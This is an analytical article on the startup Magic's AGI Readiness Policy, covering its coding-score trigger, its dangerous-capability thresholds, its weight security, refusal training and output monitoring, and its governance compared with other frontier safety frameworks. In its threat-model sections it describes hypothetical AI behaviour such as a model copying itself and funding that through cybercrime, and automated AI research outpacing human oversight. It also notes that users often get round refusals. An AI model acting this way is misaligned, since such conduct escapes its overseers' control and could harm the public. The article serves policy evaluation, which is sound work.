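# Magic's AGI Readiness Policy

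## What is Magic, and why did it write a safety policy?

Magic is an American startup that trains AI models to write software. In July 2024 it published the AGI Readiness Policy, which sets out when it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and Magic says it aims to build one. Published safety policies like Magic's are called frontier safety frameworks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all far larger companies, had one before Magic.

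Eric Steinberger, now chief executive, and Sebastian De Ro, now chief technology officer, founded Magic in 2022, according to McKay's *Magic Secures $320M Funding, Partners with Google Cloud for AI Supercomputers*. Magic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. CapitalG, one of its investors, gives that purpose in *Magic* as building and safely deploying "aligned, superhuman AGI". An aligned system pursues what the people responsible for it intend.

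Steinberger grew up in Vienna and took up AI at 14. While at university, he worked part-time at FAIR, Facebook's AI research laboratory, on reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and reward. He then dropped out and ran a climate-education charity, which he says he would never have started if he had known how close AGI was. He tells this story in *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, a friendly podcast interview by Sequoia Capital, another of Magic's investors. Most of it was recorded before the company's announcements of August 2024.

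### Much computing power, no product

McKay reports that Magic raised $117 million in February 2024, and data from the research firm PitchBook then put the company's value at $500 million. At the start of July, the month of the policy, Tong and Hu reported for Reuters in *AI coding startup Magic seeks $1.5-billion valuation in new funding round* that Magic was in talks to raise over $200 million more at three times that value. Their sources said the company, which had about 20 employees, had no revenue and nothing for sale.

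On 29 August 2024 Magic announced that the round had closed higher, at $320 million, from investors including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the trading firm Jane Street. PYMNTS, citing Magic's own post, put the total raised to date at $465 million. An archived copy of that post, *100M Token Context Windows* (2024), gives $515 million, so the company probably revised the figure later. According to the post, Magic had 23 people and 8,000 H100s, the Nvidia processors on which most large models of the time ran, or roughly 350 processors per employee. It was also planning two new computing clusters with Google Cloud, one of which could grow to tens of thousands of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

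Magic bet on expanding the context window, the amount of text or code a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). A model can learn in training, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model (anyone who copies the weights has the model). It can also learn from what a user puts into its context window. Magic reasoned that a model would write better code with a customer's whole codebase, documentation and libraries in view than if it relied on an imprecise memory of its training data. Its first model on this scale, LTM-2-mini, had a window of 100 million tokens, or about ten million lines of code.

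Memory is the usual obstacle to windows of that size, because an ordinary language model stores a record of every token it has read. Magic calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would need 51 terabytes to store a record of 100 million tokens, which would fill the memory of 638 H100s for a single user. Magic said its own method needs only a small fraction of one H100's memory, but it did not publish how the method works.

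Magic did publish a test of long context windows, called HashHop. In the standard test, the model has to find one odd sentence hidden in a novel, and it can pass by detecting the oddness without retaining the rest of the text. HashHop instead fills the window with shuffled pairs of random strings, and the model has to follow a chain from one string to the next. Random strings have no pattern to exploit, so the model has to retain all of them. After training on such strings, and when allowed to write out the intermediate steps, Magic's architecture recalled everything up to 32 million tokens and between 85 and 95 per cent at 100 million.

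Those results measure memory and are weak evidence of programming skill. Magic's prototype was several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of the day. It had built a calculator in an unfamiliar interface framework and added a password-strength meter to an open-source project, but Magic conceded that the prototype did not yet write code well enough. The company was then training a larger LTM-2 model.

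There is little sign that the larger model was ever released. LLM Reference's catalogue entry, *Magic*, still lists LTM-2-mini as the company's latest model, and the tool directory superfreshai found no product, plugin or sign-up page in June 2026. The job board startups.gallery was listing vacancies at Magic around the same time. None of these sources is strong, and a company can do a lot of work without releasing it, but together they suggest that Magic is a research firm that is still hiring and has not yet sold anything.

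### The plan to automate AI research

Magic had no product, but it wrote a policy on catastrophic risk because it wanted its models to automate AI research and code generation. On its website, which PYMNTS quoted in August 2024, the company called this the most promising path to safe AGI, because automated researchers could improve models and solve alignment more reliably than people could alone.

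Steinberger explained the reasoning to Sequoia Capital. Magic's work is largely software engineering, so a model that excelled at it could do the jobs of Magic's staff. The company could then run many copies of the model on a cluster to improve both the next models and the methods for keeping them aligned. The supply of gifted researchers would no longer limit how fast this work advanced. He called such a coding model the "minimum viable AGI" because it would create everything else, which was also why he was not interested in a video generator.

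He said software that could take a broad instruction and do the rest was "way less" than ten years away, though he advised listeners to add half to his estimates or double them. He thought the last big unsolved problem was reliability over long tasks, and he expected that using far more computation when the software runs would solve it. He also thought AGI would cost much less than $100 billion to build. If he was wrong about that, he said, Magic would not have the money.

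In the same interview, Steinberger said he wanted a system so reliable that its user would no longer review the code. With most coding tools in 2024, a programmer read the output and might notice when something had gone wrong. Without that review, safety depends much more on what the tool's developer has tested beforehand.

The plan could also create one of the dangers that Magic names in its policy. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes extracts from the policy in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under the heading "AI R&D", Magic describes a model that could effectively replace high-level machine-learning researchers, or that dramatically speeds up the growth in effective computing power behind AI. Magic writes that such a model might help dangerous abilities to spread or grow. A model that could do everyone's job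 at Magic would meet that description or come very close, so commercial success for Magic would more or less mean building a model with a dangerous capability.

The main disagreement is over whether that event would make the world safer. Steinberger hopes that automated researchers would work on alignment as well as capability. With a million copies of a first-rate researcher, he said, "maybe alignment would just be solved", though he immediately added that he was simplifying and being idealistic. METR describes the opposite possibility, in which capabilities grow or spread faster than anyone can provide oversight and safeguards. The two outcomes differ in how much each kind of research speeds up. Capability research seems easier to automate, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, while there is no agreed test for whether a model is aligned. Steinberger gave no reason to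 expect alignment research to advance as fast as capability research.

Magic's small size is less reassuring than it would be in most industries. If its plan worked, software would do the research, and how much it could do would depend on processors, of which Magic had thousands. A small firm may also be easier to steal from. In a post at the end of August 2024, weeks after publishing the policy, Magic was still looking for a head of security. The same post said that sufficiently advanced AI deserves "the same sensitivity as the nuclear industry". Magic also wanted to push for higher regulatory standards. Its 2024 models were nowhere near posing the danger it described, and the policy was a promise about later models.

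### The fourth framework

Magic did not invent the form. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, define these documents as risk management policies by which companies mean to keep the risks of their most advanced systems acceptable. The risks in question are catastrophic ones, which the three researchers take to mean at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic damage, a line they admit is somewhat arbitrary. A typical framework works through four tasks:

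- identifying the routes by which a model could cause a catastrophe, and the level of ability at which each becomes a serious danger
- testing models for those abilities
- fixing in advance which safeguards each level calls for, and the point at which the company must stop
- making sure that the company keeps to all this, for instance through outside scrutiny.

No common standard defines "acceptable", so each developer sets the level for itself.

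The scheme is attractive because a company can commit now to how it will respond if tests show its models are dangerous, without first settling whether future models will be. But this also makes the scheme weak, because the response will come in time only if the company tests early enough and chooses the right thresholds.

METR dates the concept to its own 2023 proposal, and Alaga and colleagues agree that METR played a crucial role in popularising it. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, with stricter precautions at each higher level, and was loosely based on the American government's rules for handling dangerous biological material. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which scored models from low to critical in several categories of risk. OpenAI would release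 a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or lower. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It defined "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a given field.

Alaga and colleagues count Magic's policy of July 2024 as the fourth frontier AI safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), published a month after Magic's policy, compares three detailed frameworks and mentions Magic's only in a footnote, as "another relevant policy". The footnote fairly reflected how brief Magic's document was beside the others. The December 2025 edition includes it as one of the twelve policies compared. Magic's policy was still early, since most of the sixteen companies that had promised at the Seoul summit in May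 2024 to publish their own frameworks had yet to do so when it came out.

### Stated reasons and guesses

Magic justifies the policy by saying that its "current understanding" suggests at least four threat models of concern as its systems become more capable: cyberoffense, AI R&D, autonomous replication and adaptation (a model that keeps itself running and makes copies of itself), and "potentially" biological weapons assistance. It therefore commits to developing detailed tests for these dangers, with input from relevant experts, before it deploys frontier coding models. The main duties apply only after its models pass a set score on coding tests. This reasoning fits the business plan, because a firm that expects to build an automated AI researcher within a few years has grounds to decide beforehand what it will do once it has one.

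Magic may also have had other motives. The policy appeared in the same month as the reports of fundraising talks, and a safety policy may reassure investors. It also made a company of some twenty people one of the very few with such a policy, alongside the three best-known AI developers, which may have helped its recruiting. Alaga and colleagues note that, across the industry, many AI companies want to look responsible, frameworks may one day be legally required, and some firms may engage in "safety washing", claiming more for their frameworks than the contents support. They do not accuse Magic of this. No evidence has emerged of the company's private motives, and only the timing links the policy to the fundraising.

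There is also no evidence that outsiders helped write the policy. METR would have been a natural choice, since it originated the idea of frontier safety policies and reports that it has advised developers on them, but neither METR nor Magic appears to have claimed that METR helped with this one. In the policy, Magic promises expert input only on the design of its future tests.

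## When do the policy's main duties begin?

Magic promised to run those tests only when its models came close to the best coding models then available to the public, and it chose a test score to mark that point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces much of the wording. The work was done at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk.

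The policy's main duties begin when a model scores above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a public test of coding ability, at the end of a training run. Magic must then add to the policy a full system of dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. It must also add its planned mitigations, or measures to lower the risk. It must do both before "substantial further model development" and before releasing such a model to the public.

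If Magic has not developed adequate evaluations by the time a model passes the threshold, it must halt further model development until they are ready. Magic did not define "adequate" or "substantial", and it named nobody outside the company to judge either. METR counts Magic among the eight of twelve developers that set conditions for halting development, but not among the nine that set conditions for halting deployment. That omission seems a little harsh, because Magic promises to evaluate any model beyond the coding frontier and ensure sufficient protection is in place before releasing it.

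Magic's private benchmarks can also trigger the duties. They measure how well its product does software engineering, and Magic said it would run them on the best publicly available systems too. If its own model did significantly better, Magic would treat this as evidence that it might be breaking new ground in dangerous capabilities, and the same duties would begin. Magic has not disclosed the tasks or how big a lead counts as significant, and Stelling and colleagues ask it at least to describe the tasks. The private tests may well be closer to real programming work than LiveCodeBench is, but only Magic can know when a model has passed them.

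### What the score measures

LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming-contest websites. Magic chose the part in which a model reads a problem and writes a program that must pass a set of tests. It quoted scores as pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single answer.

New contests keep supplying new problems, which is the benchmark's main attraction. A model that met a problem and its solution in training may simply repeat the solution. To guard against this, Magic used scores on problems published after the estimated date at which each model's training data ended. It listed these for the leading public models of mid-2024:

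| Model | Score | Period the problems came from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.8% | April 2024 to June 2024 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024 version) | 43.9% | May 2023 to June 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | November 2023 to June 2024 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (earlier version) | 38.8% | May 2023 to June 2024 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 38.1% | December 2023 to June 2024 |

The threshold was 1.2 percentage points above the best score on the list. The comparison is rough, because the models did not all face the same problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score covers two months of contests, while GPT-4 Turbo's covers thirteen, and a Magic model with later training data would face a different set. Stelling and colleagues also think the choice of LiveCodeBench seems arbitrary, since Magic does not link a score on it to any particular way a model could cause harm.

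Leading models have become far better at coding since July 2024, when a score of 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench was close to the frontier. Magic's promise to evaluate a model before release covers models that exceed the *current* frontier, which rises as competitors improve, but the LiveCodeBench trigger stays at 50 per cent. A new Magic model could now pass the trigger while performing well below its rivals, and on a literal reading Magic would still have to halt development if its evaluations were not ready.

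Magic may raise the threshold or change the benchmarks if public evidence emerges that models above the threshold can spread freely without a significant risk of catastrophe. The Board of Directors must approve the change, with input from outside advisers on security and AI safety, who have no veto.

### From 48 to 52 per cent

Suppose Magic had finished training a model in autumn 2024 and it had scored 48 per cent. Unless the model had also done unusually well on the private benchmarks, the main duties would not have begun. Magic could have released the model without testing it for dangerous capabilities, and could have trained a successor. A member of staff would still have had to report the coding scores and progress on the policy to the Board that quarter. Stelling and colleagues read this as a commitment to evaluate models at least quarterly, but the policy requires only a quarterly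 report, and the scores in it are for coding.

Suppose the next run produces a model that scores 52 per cent. The engineering team must immediately tell the company's leadership and the Board. If Magic has its evaluations ready, it starts running them, and the results determine whether it must tighten security and restrict what the model will do for users. It must also write the complete system into the policy before it develops the model much further. If the evaluations are not ready, Magic must stop model development until they are. In either case, Magic cannot yet release the model.

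Magic could probably still use the model internally, because the condition on release covers only public deployment. This gap would be minor for most firms, but Magic plans to automate its own research, so one of the dangers it names would first arise during internal use. A halt on development ought to stop Magic from using the new model to build a better one, but Magic does not say this explicitly.

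The four-point difference between the two scores may also mean very little. If the test had 200 problems (an invented figure), the score of a model that could solve half of all such problems would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The model could easily score 48 one time and 52 the next by chance alone. A cautious developer would start preparing some way below the threshold, but the quoted wording doesn't require Magic to do so.

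### The case for waiting

A firm with weak models has a good reason to wait, because a criminal who can already use Claude 3.5 Sonnet would gain little from a model that scores 40 per cent. Magic reasoned similarly, saying that it compares its models with public ones to see whether they risk setting a new record in dangerous capabilities.

The same thinking underlies METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models trail the leaders. It is undated but cites a paper from December 2024, so Magic cannot have worked from this version. Under the template, a developer runs only cheap tests as long as three conditions hold:

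- the model scores below set levels on tests of general ability, such as question-answering, mathematics and programming
- it scores below set levels on cheap tests related to biological weapons, cyberoffense and AI research
- the developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any of these fails, the developer must begin thorough evaluations and adopt safeguards that match the results. For example, METR suggests having technical non-experts attempt safe tasks that resemble steps in making a chemical or biological weapon, with and without the model's help. Such a study would be a heavy burden for a company of Magic's size, and it would reveal little about a model that cannot yet write decent code.

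METR's template includes LiveCodeBench, with the same 48.8 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a reference point. But METR would set the threshold substantially below the scores of early-2024 frontier models, whereas Magic set its threshold just above the best public score. The template leaves the exact figures for each developer to fill in. A lower threshold gives a developer time to build its evaluations before it needs them. Under the template, the developer also forecasts how much computing power would take a model past the threshold, and shares its scores and forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months.

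Magic instead relies on the halt to give it time to prepare. This has some merit, because a company that expects to reach the trigger has a strong reason to prepare beforehand. Otherwise, it must stop work just when it has its best model. But that is also when Magic, which would judge its own tests, would be most tempted to call a rough set of them "adequate".

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a similar rule, which METR quotes alongside Magic's. G42 first runs inexpensive benchmarks related to a hazardous capability. If its model does worse on them than another organisation's model, and evaluations have shown that other model to be definitively below the dangerous level, G42 presumes that its own model is below that level too. The second condition makes this rule safer than Magic's, which uses public models for comparison whether or not anyone has shown them to be harmless. If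 the best public models were dangerous, a slightly weaker model from Magic could be dangerous as well, and Magic might have no duty to find out.

### What a coding score can miss

Waiting is safe only if a model's coding score reaches the trigger before its dangerous abilities become serious. This is fairly plausible for AI research, since much of the work is programming. AI research is also the danger for which METR lists LiveCodeBench as a possible test, though METR also lists alternatives, such as RE-Bench, that are built around machine-learning engineering.

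Contest problems are short and self-contained. Agentic work, in which a model uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal, requires other skills, such as keeping track of a large project and recovering from mistakes. A model could therefore be mediocre at contest problems but good at working in a large codebase. Magic was more likely than most firms to build such a model because it focused on very long context windows.

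Skill at finding security flaws may not closely follow contest scores either. METR gives reference results for eyeballvul, a test of how well models detect software vulnerabilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on Magic's coding list, scored 13.1 per cent, while Claude 3 Opus, an older model that is not on the list, scored 14.1 per cent. The difference is too small to prove much, but it does not support the idea that the model that does best in programming contests is also the most capable attacker.

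Biology is even further from contest programming. A model trained mostly on code may know little biology, but it would take a biology test to confirm this. Some biology tests take little effort to run, such as the multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols in METR's template, on which human experts score 79 per cent and GPT-4o scores 57.4 per cent. Magic could have added a few such tests to its trigger without taking on the full evaluations it wanted to postpone, which seems to me the most practical criticism of the trigger's design.

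A second weakness is that Magic's policy does not commit to capability elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do during testing. Seven of the twelve developers make this commitment in their policies. METR explains that fine-tuning, better prompts and added tools can improve a model substantially after training, so a test without them may seriously underestimate what it can do. Stelling and colleagues also find that Magic's policy neither describes elicitation methods nor includes a safety margin for later improvements.

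This matters for the 50 per cent trigger because a model that solves 48 per cent of problems with a single answer might pass it if it could run its code and correct it. Magic does not say whether such a result would count. If Steinberger is right that reliability will come from extra computation when a model runs, much of the gain in ability would come after training had ended and Magic had scored the model. Magic says it monitors its systems continuously, and it may build elicitation into the detailed evaluations it has promised, but it has not committed to doing so.

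### The record so far

No LiveCodeBench score for a Magic model has been found, nor has any announcement that a model reached the trigger. The full evaluations and detailed mitigations have not been found either, but these gaps do not show that Magic took no action.

Magic has published no scores, which is unsurprising because it never committed to doing so. Stelling and colleagues find no commitment to share evaluation results with the public or to notify the authorities. Magic did say it would publicly describe its full set of mitigations by the time it finished implementing the policy. It has not published that description, so it has probably not finished.

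Magic does not appear to have revised the policy. A December 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists the published documents, has a "last updated" entry for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI but not for Magic. METR's comparison from the same month still quotes the 50 per cent trigger.

The simplest explanation is that Magic never reached the trigger, since its 2024 prototype was weak and no clear successor has followed. But Magic could have built a model that passed 50 per cent and never sold it. It would then have had to inform its leadership and Board immediately, but outsiders would have learned of it only when the expanded policy was published.

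## What must Magic do about dangerous capabilities?

Magic promised evaluations covering four "covered threat models", which are ways AI could cause a major catastrophe in the near future. For each one, Magic gives a "critical capability threshold", a level of ability that would require strong mitigations. It describes these thresholds as high-level and illustrative, but they are the closest thing it has published to a definition of a dangerous model.

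Magic notes that its list resembles the risks in the White House's executive order on AI, which included easier access to biological weapons, self-replication and the discovery of software flaws. Stelling and colleagues point out that Magic does not explain why it left out chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons or the manipulation of people. These omissions are probably minor for a company that trains coding models, but Magic could have briefly explained them.

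### Attackers, copies and germs

Magic's cyberoffense threshold is the most detailed. A model would cross it by being effective in real attacks, and Magic gives three illustrations:

- an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not know about) or of breaking critical infrastructure falls at least tenfold
- the model helps someone reach classified information from a major government that was not accessible before
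- a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer-science undergraduate, spending three months and $1 million on computing power, has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

Magic separates these three with semicolons and does not say whether one is enough. Presumably one is, since a warning system that waited for all three would work poorly.

Magic could measure the tenfold fall in cost by paying security experts to hunt for flaws with and without the model. If a flaw cost $50,000 to find without it (an invented figure), the threshold would be $5,000. But the result depends on which tools the experts have without the model, and Magic doesn't specify this baseline. Experts in 2024 could already use public models. If the baseline includes the latest public models, each new model has to cut the cost tenfold compared with the previous one. Three models in a row could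 each cut the cost to a third, a 27-fold fall in all, without any of them crossing the threshold. OpenAI avoids this problem in one of its biological thresholds by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

The undergraduate case is almost an experimental design, because it specifies the attacker's skill, time and budget. Magic could run it against a replica of a water utility's control system, for example. It would still have to define a "substantial" chance, as Stelling and colleagues also want it to do. Magic would have to use judgement for the part about state secrets, because nobody can lawfully test it on a real government.

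A model crosses the threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation if, given access to its own weights and a prompt telling it to replicate, it could keep itself running through cybercrime and use the proceeds to make any number of copies. This is cautious because the model does not have to be able to steal its weights, and nobody has to show that it would replicate unprompted. But the threshold is oddly narrow in counting only money from cybercrime. A coding model might well pay for its servers with honest freelance work, and on a literal reading it would then fall outside the threshold. METR's own description of this danger requires only that the model generate revenue.

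Testers could check each step, such as renting a server, installing a copy or earning some money, in a closed environment. They would then have to judge whether a model that passed each step could copy itself without limit while banks and hosting companies tried to stop it. Among the twelve developers in METR's comparison, only Magic lists autonomous replication by name as a covered threat. OpenAI places it in a category for further research.

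Magic describes biological weapons assistance broadly as expert-level guidance from the model that makes bioweapons easier to develop or more severe. It also gives a narrower description, in which the model enables a malicious non-expert to synthesise a viable pandemic agent, or an expert to synthesise a novel biological threat. A model that helped a novice produce anthrax, which hardly spreads between people, would fit only the broad description. Anthropic's lower threshold for such weapons would cover the anthrax case, since it requires only significant help to people with basic technical training. No company can test a model by having people make a real bioweapon, so any test would use harmless substitutes, and someone would have to judge how much these reveal about the model's ability to help with a real one.

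### How specific is the AI research threshold?

AI R&D is the dangerous capability closest to Magic's business plan. Anthropic and OpenAI also have thresholds for it, and the versions below are from METR's December 2025 comparison.

| Framework | Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Magic, AGI Readiness Policy (July 2024) | Only one | Dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute, or effectively replace high-level machine-learning researchers |
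| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| Anthropic, same version | AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up effective scaling |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | High | Have the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
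| OpenAI, same version | Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

Effective compute accounts for better methods as well as more processors. A new training method that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute.

Magic is about as specific as Anthropic on acceleration. Both companies call it "dramatic" without giving a rate. OpenAI does give a rate, with the example of going from its model o1 to its model o3 in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. The faster pace has to last for several months, so OpenAI could confirm that the threshold had been crossed only well after the acceleration began. OpenAI calls this sustained acceleration a lagging indicator and treats the superhuman researcher as the leading one.

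Magic's threshold for a model replacing people is higher than Anthropic's. A model that could do a junior researcher's job but not a senior one's would cross Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold but might not cross Magic's. This gap matters because Magic could run many copies of such a model at once. Magic has no lower threshold to show that it is nearing this one, although it promised to define plans later for "a range of dangerous capability thresholds". The comparison is a little unfair to Magic, which wrote its policy nine or ten months before the other two versions came out. Its threshold was reasonable for a first draft, but Magic has not published a revised version.

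### Guarding the weights

A model's coding score only triggers Magic's evaluations. Magic applies security measures and deployment mitigations, or halts development, if there is evidence that the model is "proficient" at one of the four threats. Magic does not say whether proficiency means reaching the critical threshold or a lower level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) merges these two steps in its summary, treating the benchmark thresholds as the trigger for both.

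The security measures come first because the others depend on them. Magic can train a model to refuse harmful requests and can monitor its outputs, but someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to comply and run it where Magic can't monitor it. Magic therefore commits to two security measures, based on a report about securing model weights from RAND, an American research institute.

One measure is to secure weights and code until theft is "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers "and eventually state-level actors". Magic gives no date for "eventually". The other is internal compartmentalisation, using strong access controls and authentication to limit who can reach the training systems, code and weights. This protects against dishonest staff as well as outsiders who steal an employee's login. It may be hard in a company as small as Magic, where one engineer often does several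 jobs and needs access to most of the system.

Magic writes that it "will" implement both measures, which is a firm commitment, but it names no security level and lists no specific controls. Google DeepMind, which also draws on RAND's work, names a level for each danger: level 2 for biological and cyber threats, level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for one that can automate it. An outside expert could check whether a company meets a given level, but Magic's policy leaves much less to check.

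The timing worries me more, because Magic's duty begins when it sees evidence of a dangerous ability, and by then the weights already exist. Good defences take months to build, and a spy who copied the model in the meantime would keep it. Microsoft applies basic protections to any model that its early screening covers, and adds stronger ones if tests find high risk. Magic could have promised similar protections for any model that passed its coding trigger, without waiting for the evaluation results.

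### Refusing and monitoring

If the evaluations find a dangerous ability, Magic must put deployment mitigations in place before it makes the model available for "wide use". A trial with a few chosen customers might not count as wide use. Magic leaves the choice of mitigations open and gives two examples of what it "might" employ.

The first example is harm refusal, in which Magic would train the model to turn down requests for help in causing harm, such as writing a cyber exploit. Refusal training mostly leaves the ability in place and teaches the model not to use it, although Magic says that its mitigations aim to "disable" dangerous capabilities. Users often find ways round the refusals. Refusal is also awkward for a coding company, because customers who want the model to find security holes in their own software need the same skill as attackers, and a model that refused all such work would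 be safer but much less useful.

The other example, output monitoring, would catch some of what refusal misses. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, would check the model's answers and flag or block serious misuse. Magic says it "may" use such techniques, and that automated detection "may also apply" to its own staff's use of the model. Including staff matters because both examples are designed mainly for malicious customers, and a model that refused to help Magic's own researchers would defeat the company's purpose.

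Magic expects to need other kinds of mitigation too, but it postponed specifying them, along with the plan for matching mitigations to levels of danger and the rules for evaluating models during training. Stelling and colleagues object that a company should do as much of this planning as possible before it develops a model, in case the model turns out more dangerous than expected. Magic could reply that detailed plans for a system nobody has built would be guesswork, and it says that it prefers commitments based on evidence to "speculations". This is a fair defence of leaving out the technical details, but a weaker one for leaving out answers to basic questions, such as how effective a refusal system must be before release. Magic could have answered that with a provisional figure.

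### The halt and the red line

Magic has two different rules for stopping development. The halt described earlier depends only on whether Magic has its evaluations ready, not on how dangerous the model is.

Under the other rule, which applies after testing, Magic will adopt its safety measures if the risk from any of the four threats passes a "red-line". These measures include delaying or pausing development "in the worst case". The pause would last until Magic had mitigated or contained the dangerous capability.

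Suppose Magic's tests are ready, and ten student teams use the model to help them attack a replica of a power grid. If three succeed, the model is clearly proficient, and Magic would have to tighten security and add mitigations before wide release. It is much less clear whether Magic would also have to stop developing the model. Magic does not say whether the red line is the same as the critical threshold, whether three successes in ten would cross it, or what counts as the worst case. Magic could decide that refusal training and monitoring were enough and continue development.

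Magic has a stricter rule for missing tests than for bad results. Without tests it "will halt", while a model that fails them leads to a pause only in the worst case. This makes some sense, because a company may be able to manage a danger once it has measured it, but not before. But a firm stopping rule is most valuable when the results are bad, since that is when the company would most like to continue. G42 has a firmer rule, under which it must pause further development of a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the security level the model requires. OpenAI's guidelines likewise call for a halt at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

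The word "contained" is also vague. Magic might consider a model contained if it stayed on the company's own servers behind strong access controls. That would be sensible for a model that can help make a pandemic agent. But if a model can replace AI researchers, Magic's staff could still use it to build a successor, which is the use Magic has in mind. Stelling and colleagues ask Magic to define sufficient mitigation and containment, and to explain how it would withdraw a model already in use.

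### Who decides?

Magic's engineering team is responsible for the coding benchmarks, "potentially" with outside advisers. An internal team will develop and run the dangerous capability evaluations, and it may include security researchers and specialists in the relevant subjects. Magic does not say how much the two teams would overlap. Magic is a small company, so the people who build a model may well also test it.

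Magic doesn't say who declares that a model has crossed a red line, or who approves its release afterwards. Stelling and colleagues find no named owner for any of the risks, no executive in charge of risk and no internal audit. A company of twenty doesn't need a full set of committees, but Magic could have named one person responsible. At OpenAI the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and at Cohere, another AI developer, the chief scientist does, so outsiders know who is responsible even if they dislike the arrangement. Magic also describes no way for employees to report that they think the company is breaking its policy, whereas Anthropic lets staff do so anonymously.

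The Board of Directors is the main check on management, but the quarterly reports it receives don't have to include the results of the dangerous capability evaluations. The requirement to notify it immediately also covers only coding scores. The directors could therefore receive every required report and never learn that a model had helped students break into a power grid.

Magic needs the Board's approval to change its coding threshold or benchmarks, but it doesn't apply this procedure to other changes. It says it may add threat models, and it plans to adapt its "safety measures and commitments" as it observes the risks of its systems, but it sets no schedule for these changes. Neither METR nor Stelling and colleagues quote a rule about who must approve a weaker security measure or a higher red line. Anthropic's board must approve any change to its policy, and the company promises to publish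 the new version, with a log of the differences, before it takes effect. Magic makes no such promise in the passages that METR and Stelling and colleagues quote, so it could perhaps loosen a safeguard without telling anyone outside the company.

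## Does the policy meet the Seoul commitments, and how do outside assessors rate it?

Magic later promised, outside the policy, to be open about such changes. In February 2025 it joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that companies first made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories agree to publish a safety framework and to explain publicly any later change in their approach and the reasons for it.

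The UK government, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, named sixteen initial signatories in its press release, and Magic was not among them. Magic published its policy two months later. It was still not on the list in September 2024, the date of the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI policy documents. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has an update note dated 7 February 2025 that mentions "additional organisations" without naming them. MLex (2025), a news service, reported that day that they were Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

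The companies had agreed to publish their frameworks by the AI summit in Paris, which opened three days later. Magic had published its policy before signing, so it had already met this central commitment. Many other companies took longer to publish. Of the twenty that have now signed, METR lists twelve with a published framework and six with none, including the French developer Mistral AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, have published documents of a different kind.

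### Eight pledges

The Seoul text has eight numbered commitments. Magic wrote its policy before it signed them and does not appear to have revised it since, so the policy meets some commitments better than others.

| What signatories promise | What Magic's policy contains | Does the policy supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Tests before the release of models beyond the coding frontier; rules for testing during training come later | Partly |
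| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk, with explanations and examples, and watch how close models come | Four thresholds with examples, but little on how Magic chose them | Mostly |
| III. Explain how they will choose and apply mitigations | Two security measures and two possible deployment mitigations; the rest comes later | Partly |
| IV. Say what they will do if a model crosses a threshold, and stop if they cannot control the risk | Mitigations before wide release, and a pause "in the worst case" | Partly |
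| V. Keep improving their methods and check that mitigations are adequate | A general promise to adapt, with no checks on mitigations | Barely |
| VI. Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Tasks for engineers, an internal testing team and the Board, but nobody in charge of risk | Partly |
| VII. Report publicly on all this, and share more with trusted bodies such as their home government | A promise to publish the full mitigations, and nothing for governments | Barely |
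| VIII. Explain how outsiders help to assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it | Experts advise on tests and on changes to the coding threshold; nothing on adherence | Partly |

Magic's policy matches the Seoul commitments best on thresholds. Under the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Magic's example of an undergraduate attacker with three months and $1 million comes fairly close to meeting that standard. But signatories should also set their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate. Magic promises expert input on its tests rather than its thresholds, and it doesn't mention consulting a government.

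The Seoul commitments and Magic's policy both include a rule for stopping, but the conditions differ. Signatories at Seoul agree, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Magic promises a pause only in an undefined "worst case", so it could follow its own policy and still continue developing a model that it had promised at Seoul not to develop.

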